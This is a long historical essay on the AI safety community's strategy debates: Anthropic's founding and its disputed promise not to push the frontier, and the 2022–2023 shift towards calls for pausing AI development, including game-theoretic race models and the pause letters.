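The evidence about Amodei is thinner, consisting mainly of what he told a journalist in 2019 and what Ngo understands him to have argued inside OpenAI before he left to found Anthropic. Ngo originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power. He withdrew this claim after one reader pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo doesn't clearly remember whether the team justified releasing ChatGPT on safety grounds, but he expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't.

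Critics infer that many of the safety arguments were rationalisations. Ngo says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he can speak with authority about his own motives. His evidence about other people is less direct. He notes that Christiano's defence of RLHF did not discuss the InstructGPT result, and that he could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there. Both are reasons to read the defence carefully, but Ngo also says that it is normal not to criticise your employer in public. He says that Altman was lying about his motives when he talked about overhangs. The plans for chip factories show that the overhang argument did not restrain Altman, but he may have changed his mind, or believed the argument without caring much about it.

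One reader objected that Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI for a small organisation that does theoretical research, which is odd for people who mainly wanted money and influence. Ngo replied that after a few years at a leading company there is less to gain by staying. That may be true, but if his theory can explain both staying and leaving, neither is much evidence for it.

Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised one of the early RLHF papers, on summarising text. He liked that the researchers had expected the method to break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo was surprised, and said this perhaps moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight.

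## 2021 to 2024: Anthropic and the case for a safety company at the frontier

At the start of 2021, seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led the training of GPT-3, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers now distrusted it enough to start a rival, as OpenAI's founders had done when they distrusted DeepMind.

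### Why they left

In public, the founders explained this in mild terms. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei called the company a "focused research bet" by people who had worked together for years. Dario Amodei described the bet as scaling plus safety. They had been pursuing it inside a larger organisation and wanted one that made every strategic decision with it in mind. Fortune (2023) reported that Dario had left to build a more trusted model.

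Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* gives a harsher account. Some of the group, including Dario Amodei, complained to members of OpenAI's board about Sam Altman. They felt he had let them argue about the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided both. Hao thinks the split was about safety but also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI was developed. The two motives are hard to separate, since anyone who believes the head of an AI company can't be trusted has a safety reason to want that power.

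They also had a reason to leave and start building quickly. Several of them had helped discover the scaling laws, which had convinced the group that powerful AI was coming soon. The laws also implied that each generation of models would cost far more to train than the last, so a new company would soon be unable to catch up. One of those who left told Hao that they were "on a clock".

### Who paid

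Most of Anthropic's well-known early investors came from the AI risk communities. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, among the first. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested early, as did FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX held roughly 8% of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by Augment, a marketplace for private shares. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for at least $884 million.

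The movement supplied people as well as money, since its career advisers recommended Anthropic to engineers. Google, Salesforce and Amazon later invested much larger sums, so the early supporters mattered most when the company had no product to sell. Many of these supporters gave money or labour partly because of what they thought Anthropic intended to do, which is why the later argument about its promises became so bitter.

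### Research, money and influence

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, argues that serious safety research needs the most capable models. It says some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, including debate and Constitutional AI (in which a model helps correct its own answers using a written list of principles), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them.

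Dario Amodei had given an example in the 2022 interview. A model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as the model gets larger. But a model with 5 billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion succeeded 70% or 80% of the time. Somebody who studied only the smaller model would have had no warning that the larger one could do this.

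This part of the argument would be weaker if people without frontier models kept making the important discoveries, or if the other companies gave outsiders enough access to do the work. Amodei conceded some of this in 2022, when he said that academics without large models could do part of the research on the inner workings of networks. At that time he also argued only for having models "reasonably close to state of the art", which costs less than leading and is probably less harmful. By August 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he doubted that a company working with less advanced models could learn fast enough to be worthwhile, but neither he nor anyone else had measured how much a safety laboratory loses by being a year behind.

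Building frontier models also requires revenue. Amodei agreed on the podcast that the best models of 2023 had cost about $100 million each to train, and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what Anthropic would do when the cost reached $10 billion. Amodei saw three possibilities: the company could fall behind, it could find the money and accept the trade-offs, or the danger might by then be serious enough for companies or governments to decide to scale more slowly. He hoped for the third and said Anthropic would support it.

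Anthropic had already begun to follow the second course. In April 2023 the press obtained its pitch to investors, which described a plan to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best at the time. This approach brought in a lot of money. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter and expected its annualised revenue, which was $4 billion in July 2025, to pass $50 billion in the summer of 2026.

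The money supports the safety case only if Anthropic can still act against its commercial interest when it has to. If its releases or cuts to testing repeatedly followed the competition and ignored the risks, that would be evidence that it can't. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak found it troubling that the document never discusses anybody's incentives, although founders, funders and staff would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He wrote that if the company claims it will resist, it needs to justify that claim at length.

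Amodei might agree. He told Patel that he wanted people to judge Anthropic as a bureaucratic institution with incentives, because "friendly faces can be misleading". His main answer to those incentives was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake who would gradually gain the power to appoint most of the company's board. Anthropic had to tell every conventional investor about it. But critics point out that the directors added since then have no obvious background in catastrophic risk, and that some, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix, are known for building large technology companies. A trust like this matters most in a crisis, and its appointments in quiet years are weak evidence of how it would act in one.

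Finally, a company at the frontier can influence its rivals and the law. Amodei calls influencing rivals a "race to the top". Anthropic used its interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, to attract talented recruits, and he said competitors then began similar work whether or not it had been a priority for them. He admitted that rivals are harder to influence on computer security, because a company must keep many of its precautions secret. Anthropic hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied the training of stronger models to stronger safeguards, would also influence rivals.

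This claim would fail if rivals copied Anthropic's products and ignored its safety work, or if the company used its influence to weaken the rules. Daniela Amodei said in 2022 that after working in the heavily regulated payments business, she was amazed at how little regulation AI had. Two years later, Anthropic pressed California's legislators to narrow an AI safety bill, SB 1047, especially by removing the state's power to enforce it before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Dario Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics see a company fighting regulation, but Anthropic may also have thought the first draft was bad, and we can't tell from one bill which explanation is right.

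*Core views* also describes when the whole plan should be dropped, using three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as RLHF are almost enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world can prevent such systems from being built. The company pledged to act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

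When Patel asked how likely each scenario was, Amodei declined to give numbers and said he cared more about what could change them. He would start to believe that the problem was very hard if interpretability showed that training moved a model's faults around without removing them. This is a real test, but it has no threshold, and it depends on a science that he said was nowhere near ready. *Core views* warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so years of good behaviour from weak models should not reassure anyone much. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the idea that people would be unable to control AI. Seeing no evidence of danger is a lower standard than the one the company had set itself, which was to look for evidence of safety.

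### The Claude that stayed inside

Anthropic finished training the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core views* explains that the company generally keeps its capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tries to be careful about demonstrating new abilities even when it publishes nothing.

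In the toy model of the race argument, this was an attempt to join the race while keeping d, the risk added by haste, close to zero. It is also the best evidence that the founders meant what they said, because a young company gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. But Anthropic's restraint can't have delayed the boom by more than about eight months, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to offer Claude to customers, on the grounds that the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Claude 2 followed in July and was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

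Holding back a release does not bring d to zero, as Amodei acknowledged. When Patel asked him about luring physicists into AI, he replied that there were many such side effects and that "we're causing GPUs to exist", meaning the chips used for training. He thought much of this, but not all, would have happened without Anthropic, and he regarded it as a downside that comes with building frontier models.

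### Had Anthropic promised to stay behind?

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. Anthropic wrote of pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities, and hypothesized that being at the frontier was the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Many readers of LessWrong were shocked, because they believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier.

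The company had published no such promise. The closest it came was Dario Amodei's statement in 2022 that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than everyone else's, and that Anthropic should avoid stirring up excitement about the latest advances. *Core views* expresses a wish and an intention to be thoughtful. The Responsible Scaling Policy limits how fast the company may scale by how quickly it can put safeguards in place, but does not require it to stay behind anyone, so a careful reader of these texts could have expected Claude 3.

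Amodei's private statements seem to have been stronger. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong discussion of the release, quotes Moskovitz's understanding that there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern talked to Amodei at length in late October 2022 and described the conversation in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*. He came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but release only the second-best and wait for someone else to move first, so that it could keep up without speeding up the race.

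Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023, disagreed. He had talked regularly with its senior staff before joining and had basically never heard of this promise. They used to say that they wanted to think carefully about releases and advance capabilities for the sake of safety, and it had always been clear to him that these were general thoughts about strategy. He attributed the rest to honest miscommunication and to distortion as people repeated what they had heard. Another participant, who had spoken to more of the people involved, offered to bet heavily against that explanation.

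Retelling could explain what the wider community believed. Many people had heard the supposed promise second-hand, and the word "meaningfully" was probably lost as it was repeated. Moskovitz and Gwern had both heard from Amodei himself, so retelling doesn't explain their accounts. But both accounts are recollections, and a listener can easily mistake a description of current policy for a commitment to keep it.

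The investor pitch made matters worse by predicting that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Some readers took this to mean that Amodei had told investors he would win while telling worried friends he would not try to. Gwern saw no contradiction, because Anthropic could be in second place and still be impossible for newcomers to catch. He imagined a market with two leaders, in which a newcomer would have to spend $10 billion to compete and the leaders could then ruin it by cutting prices or releasing better models they had been holding back. A critic answered that "anyone" in a pitch for a billion dollars surely included OpenAI, and that few investors would pay for a promise never to have the best product. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised far more while telling investors to think of their money as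 something like a donation.

People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. Anthropic's headline comparison was with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test for which both had scores, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that engineers had reported higher results for the newer model. On a set of 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. But Opus did very well on a test of graduate-level science, and some people who had played down the release changed their minds after using it for programming. One commenter thought Anthropic was in the wrong either way, because either its advertising was misleading or Claude 3 really was ahead and the company had misled the people who trusted it to hold back.

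A model can be a little better than its rivals without meaningfully advancing the frontier, but Anthropic did not use this defence. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong thread about the next release, a commenter reported asking the company directly and being told that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. The commenter thought the Responsible Scaling Policy gave a coherent reason for this, because under it the company assesses a model by the harm it could do and can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's.

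The most plausible account is that the policy changed. One commenter guessed that until about mid-2022 Anthropic meant to stay at the frontier without pushing it, and that it gave this up in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps when ChatGPT made the race "hot". This fits Anthropic's withholding of Claude, Gwern's conversation a month before ChatGPT, and the April 2023 pitch. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* similarly describes holding back as Anthropic's "vibe around 2022" rather than a hard public commitment.

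Anthropic could have changed the policy honestly, and it had a reason to, since holding back protected much less once OpenAI had released ChatGPT. But it neither announced nor explained a change, and for months after the launch it left its supporters to argue about what it had promised. Even if nobody lied, Anthropic had done little to correct a belief that made safety-minded engineers and donors more willing to help it. People who now rely on its leaders' private statements have good reason to ask for them in writing.

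### "Moderate accelerationists"

The harshest criticism, which does not depend on any promise, comes from a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It argues that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, first scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then creating another competitor. According to the essay, each of these brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing they did afterwards could make up for it.

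The essay relies on Hao's reporting that other companies were slow to follow. After GPT-3, Google's head of AI research urged the company to pool its computing power to train one giant model, but its leaders agreed only when ChatGPT frightened them. The essay also describes a pattern in which founders who worry about safety raise money and recruit from people who share that worry, come to depend on a technology giant for computing power, and lose their supporters' trust. Those supporters then back the next founders. This had happened with DeepMind and OpenAI, and the author thought it was happening again. By October 2024 Anthropic was selling a model that could operate a computer by itself, which would have alarmed safety researchers ten years earlier.

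The author acknowledges that his case is unbalanced and that none of the releases he lists was a major advance on the state of the art. He thinks Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but still reckless. His argument relies heavily on his belief that nobody can make AGI safe enough. If safety research can't succeed, no amount of it can compensate for even a small acceleration.

A reader disputed that premise in a long reply. He accepted that GPT-3 had clearly sped things up with no direct safety benefit. But he thought it helped indirectly to have companies at the frontier that take the risk seriously, and that leaving the frontier to people who don't care about the risk would be much worse than losing some time. He considered speed secondary unless one believes that practical work at the companies is almost certain to fail and that theory developed elsewhere might succeed. The author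 answered that people with very different outlooks had reached the same conclusion as he had, but agreed that his underlying disagreement with the reader was about whether the companies' approach to alignment could work.

*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* gives some support for the indirect benefits, judging that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had improved OpenAI's alignment research and safety commitments. But it also suggests that OpenAI might spend more on alignment if it had a larger lead. Anthropic's good intentions do not remove this problem, which OpenAI had created for DeepMind by narrowing its lead.

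*Anthropic AI made the right call* defends Anthropic on economic grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors might give it X billion dollars, expecting a monopoly. With two comparable companies, each might get only a third of X because competition would reduce profits, so total spending on AI would fall by a third. This argument holds if everyone knows the size of the market, but Anthropic's success may also have persuaded investors that the market was bigger than they had thought. By June 2026, a shortage of capital had not slowed either company, and Fortune was reporting that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

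The reader who defended the companies distinguished their founders from the people who might work for them. He thought it fair to say that Anthropic's leaders had significantly sped up the arrival of advanced AI, but that one more engineer would hardly change the date and might do a lot for safety. That is plausible for someone who joins a small team working on a neglected safety problem. But an engineer who would be one of hundreds improving the next model may contribute as little to safety as to speed.

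## 2022 to 2023: the turn towards slowing AI down

By 2022, people who feared AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but very few of them were trying to slow AI down. Matthew Barnett wrote in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that before 2022, almost no one in the AI risk communities demanded immediate, strict regulation. By the time he wrote this, in September 2023, such demands were common.

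### Why so few people wanted to slow AI

Readers of Scott Alexander's blog posts about AI safety most often asked him why the movement wasn't fighting the AI companies. He answered in August 2022 with a post called "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" It begins by comparing AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

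One of his reasons was that the companies were useful allies. They paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams the latest models. The safety field also had to recruit AI researchers, who mostly liked AI research and were neutral or friendly towards safety. If the safety movement attacked their work, these researchers might come to see the movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Many safety researchers' jobs also depended on this alliance, which gave them a personal reason to find the argument convincing.

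His other main reason was that less careful developers might win the race to superintelligence. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that responded to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand their lead to companies like Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether his readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044. American regulation could slow both, but then China might get it in 2048.

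Alexander said that he had made up the dates, and that if the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years might transform alignment research. Suppose OpenAI would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and Facebook, finishing in the same year, would run a 30% risk. Letting Facebook win four years later is better only if the delay cuts its risk by more than 2.5 percentage points a year. If the delay is thirty years, the cut needs to exceed only a third of a point a year. His conclusion therefore depended on assuming that a campaign could not delay AI by much, and he gave little evidence for that.

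He was not confident about the alternatives either. When he told AI policy specialists that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than aligning a superintelligence, and he conceded the point. But when he asked what the plan was, they said that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be secret. He called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

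### Grace's answer

Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, had spent months collecting reasons not to slow AI down and arguing with the people who gave them. On 22 December, she published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), a reply to Alexander and many others. Her main complaint was that people in her circle applied a double standard. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, and when that proved hard, they dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. She leaned towards thinking that people should try to slow AI soon, but she was not sure. She mainly wanted people to think about it before ruling it out.

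She argued that people hold back valuable technologies all the time, in reply to those who thought nobody could. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The biologists who first combined DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on their own experiments, then agreed rules for continuing. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without a formal international agreement, and a scientist who edited babies' genes in China went to prison. Technologies also stall when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939, while about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses.

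These examples are good evidence against the claim that technology is unstoppable, but weaker evidence about AI, because few of these technologies seemed likely to bring their developers as much money or military power.

Grace then modelled the arms race as a game in which two players each have ten units of wealth and can spend one unit to build weapons. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In a second version, which she called the suicide race, everyone loses everything if either player builds. In a third, if either or both build, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. The table shows one player's payoffs.

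| Game | Neither builds | You build alone | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of disaster | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, it is best to build whether or not your rival does. In the suicide race, it is best not to build, even if your rival does. In the third game, it is best to do the same as your rival. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%.

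The game's payoffs treat human extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. With those payoffs, racing seems to be the better choice for most people in the debate, who put the risk from AI well below 45%. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to about 8% and the upper one stays at 90%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should then hold back if the rival will hold back, and race if the rival races. The model is crude, but it shifts the argument from speed to whether anybody can reach an agreement with the rival and check that the rival is keeping to it.

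She also built a more complicated model, in which each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and one side's safety work partly helps the other. In her example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of killing everyone and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival does no safety work, and has a 5% chance of spoiling the future even with a safe AI. If you put all your effort into safety, you are certain to lose the race, but half the benefit of your work passes to the rival. This is still your best choice, because on a rough calculation your work cuts the combined risk from 14% to 7%, while letting the rival win adds about 2.5 points. Grace did not think her models were very good, but she thought they were better than the intuition that you must race because the other side is racing.

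The example depends on the rival using your research. When Grace argued about this with friends, they replied that the rival might not use it and might also have worse values. She doubted that foreign values would be much worse, since any humans helped by vast intelligence would have a similar chance of creating a good future.

She was also irritated by the word "we". Her friends would say that if "we" slowed down, China would win, as if they were advising the American government. But she argued that if only fear of China kept America from passing strict laws, then China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia for a survey, around a hundred had replied, and the experience was much like writing to Americans.

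Alexander had also worried about betraying friends in the companies. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, had warned that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Grace accepted that the companies might retaliate, but objected to calling a request for caution a betrayal. In the surveys she had seen, the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of causing human extinction, so many researchers had reason to welcome the request. She also pointed out that most people did not belong to the AI safety community and had no such friendships to lose.

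She thought people were easier to convince than her colleagues supposed. Strangers she talked to, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago, were often worried already. She guessed that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI companies would be enough to slow AI development considerably, though she admitted she had little evidence for this. Regulators' ignorance didn't trouble her either, because badly designed rules usually slow an industry down, which was the aim.

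To people who thought a delay of a year or two was pointless, she replied that a year gives the world eight billion person-years to do something useful. It also gives politics and public opinion time to change, as opinion did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. In response to the claim that fast progress now was safer because it prevented an overhang, she said only that it could go either way.

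Grace also described some less respectable motives. Some of her friends hoped that AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others found the project of building minds too interesting to oppose, or disliked being on the same side as Luddites. She had no data on how common these motives were, but she was writing as an insider, and they help explain why people who eagerly took on enormous technical problems gave up so quickly on political ones.

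### From "death with dignity" to GPT-4

Yudkowsky had lost hope before Grace wrote. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and in November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was a joke, but his colleagues confirmed that his pessimism was serious.

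He argued that since humanity would almost certainly not solve alignment, people should aim to improve its chances even if they remained terrible. He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that improved the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 earned as much dignity as one that improved them from 1:10 to 2:10. He warned readers against desperate schemes and against lying to keep people's spirits up. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, objected that this framing was depressing and would make people less effective. It urged people to look instead for "outs", a term for cards that could still win a losing game.

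In that post, Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was not mainly social or political, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He did not call for governments to stop AI. He and Alexander strongly disagreed about the danger, but both thought that if the careful companies held back, Facebook would build advanced AI instead.

Meanwhile AI was improving faster than many people had expected. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model solved half the problems in a standard set of competition mathematics questions, which forecasters hired the previous year had not expected until around 2025. ChatGPT followed in November. Microsoft unveiled its aggressive Bing chatbot in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks later, on 14 March. On the day of the Bing announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he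 wanted people to know "we made them dance". People who had hoped that companies would slow down as they got close to dangerous AI could now see how companies behaved when they competed.

### The letters of 2023

The next public demand came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and Tallinn had co-founded. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public, verifiable and joined by all the important developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose it. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could enforce. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future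 systems, and added, "That point is now."

The open letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Bengio co-signed on 29 March, as Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Musk also signed, and launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. Some readers of the website Hacker News had already suspected that the letter was an attempt by the losers of a race to hold back the winner. It was fair to suspect this of Musk, but it is a poor explanation for why thousands of people with no AI company to protect signed too.

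Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. Hassabis told his biographer, Mallaby, that a pause would be useless unless the whole world joined, including China, and that nobody could monitor it. He also thought a long moratorium would let chips improve until a prodigy in his parents' garage had the computing power of a data centre, whereas in 2023 only a few companies led the field and their heads knew each other.

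Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that AI had taken more than sixty years to get this far and making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He expected that if anyone built such an AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to shut down the large computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient.

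His most notorious proposal was that the countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even if it belonged to a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. Two days later, he denied some critics' claim that he had suggested using nuclear weapons. He said he meant that the allies should accept some risk that the other side would use them, and should announce this in advance because, he argued, unclear threats had helped to start both world wars.

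In 2001 Yudkowsky had told people who wanted a worldwide ban on AI to try banning nuclear weapons first. He had not become much more optimistic about bans since then, but he had come to think that everything else would fail too. He wrote in the same clarification that he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal.

A journalist asked about the essay at a White House press briefing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, one reader was appalled that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to military strikes, and saw it as a warning about following a calculation of consequences wherever it leads. A reader on LessWrong preferred Yudkowsky's version to the six-month letter but planned to sign the letter anyway, to build momentum.

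On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 prominent people signed, including the three company heads who had refused in March. This statement was much easier to sign because it asked nobody to slow down. Hassabis told Mallaby that he would have liked a line about the benefits of AI, but signed because it was important for credible people to reject the idea that there was no risk. The statement made the danger a respectable subject for governments to discuss, but it did not commit the companies to anything.

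The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI that spring to campaign publicly for a halt. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked at a think tank, took charge of its American side. According to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she organised two protests within a few months, one against Meta's policy of releasing its models for anyone to download and one before the British government's AI summit. Protests were new to these communities. The moderator jacobjacob arranged her discussion with the video-maker Rob Miles, *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, because he could not work out what to think of the protests.

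### People who changed their minds and people who had just arrived

Some of those who now favoured slowing AI down had changed their position. Alexander is the clearest case because he explained his views both before and after. In August 2022 he saw little reason to turn against the AI companies. In *Pause For Thought*, published in October 2023, he was willing to consider a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise a pause short enough to avoid falling behind hostile countries. He still gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world and still worried about China. But he now noted that most arguments that a pause was impossible did not count against trying for one, since America could open negotiations and sign only if enough other countries did.

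Yudkowsky's change was larger but took longer. In 2000 he wanted to build AI as fast as possible, from late 2002 he considered himself unready to build it, and in 2023 he wanted governments to stop everyone from building it. MIRI followed him. In spring 2023, LessWrong's team also closed the offices it ran for AI safety researchers, which was another sign of doubt about the old strategy.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, were newcomers to the debate over AI risk. Neither had supported racing to build safe AI first or spent years on MIRI's kind of theory. Both now thought AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio wrote that summer that he now expected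 human-level AI in five to twenty years, having previously thought it might take up to a century.

Bengio and Hinton's arrival made the AI risk communities look more united in favour of slowing down than their long-standing members were. It was also better evidence than the conversion of another LessWrong user would have been, because they had made their careers outside these communities and had much to lose by suggesting that their life's work might be a mistake. But they know each other well and reacted to the same few models, so their judgements weren't fully independent.

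### Shorter timelines or despair?

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, suggested in September 2023 that the turn came partly because many people had come to believe that technical progress on alignment was hopeless. He considered this belief unreasonable, since even leading experts have often badly underestimated how fast science would advance. A reader replied that people had changed their minds because they expected AGI sooner, not because they thought alignment had become harder. The reader argued that having less time to solve alignment made a pause more useful. Someone who expects AGI in fifteen years, on this view, might reasonably think that pausing now would be useless or even harmful.

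The two explanations have different implications. Shorter timelines alone give people good reason to become more interested in a pause of a few years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 3% chance of solving alignment in any given year. If AGI is thirty years away, a five-year pause raises the chance of solving alignment in time from 60% to 66%. If AGI is ten years away, the same pause raises it from 26% to 37%, nearly twice the gain.

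If AGI is ten years away but the yearly chance of success is 0.3% because the whole approach is wrong, a five-year pause raises the overall chance from 3% to about 4%, and a hundred-year pause raises it only to 28%. Somebody who believes this should have little interest in a short pause and should want a halt until people find a completely different approach.

Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the letter is consistent with despair about alignment. Hinton's and Bengio's changes of position are consistent with shorter timelines, and neither had an alignment programme of his own to despair of. But neither explanation shows why Yudkowsky called for a halt when he did, since he was already in despair by April 2022 and did not call for one until nearly a year later. In the TIME essay, he wrote that he had felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry, on hearing about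 the risk of extinction, said that maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this reaction saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

MIRI explained its own change similarly in its April 2024 newsletter, saying it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. Barnett also attributed the communities' change mostly to better AI and more public attention.

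This third cause explains a lot, because before ChatGPT a campaign for a halt would have had almost no audience, even though despair and shorter timelines gave people reasons to want one. It doesn't explain everything. Grace had been making her case for months before publishing it, mostly before ChatGPT appeared. She thought the earlier objections had simply been bad, and people she argued with seemed to move towards her view.

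### The 2023 debate and the case against a pause

Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, organised the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* that September. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it could work and whether it would help. None of them would defend a six-month pause starting immediately. Alexander concluded that the letter had been a compromise that people had signed to show support for several different positions.

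Some preferred what he called a surgical pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had the best models to study. It would last as long as the leaders' advantage allowed. If China were two years behind, for example, the West could pause for just under two years. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is. One anonymous researcher at a leading company wanted a pause to depend on whether tests found dangerous abilities. David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted governments to start by monitoring computing power and building a regulator, as steps towards an international agreement. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted a complete stop.

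Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the fullest case against any pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that researchers make AI safe by testing ideas, noticing failures and correcting them, and that a pause would limit these tests to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3, she wrote, alignment researchers had mostly produced theory, and much of it had been worse than useless because it taught people misleading ways of thinking. She expected a pause to return alignment research to that state.

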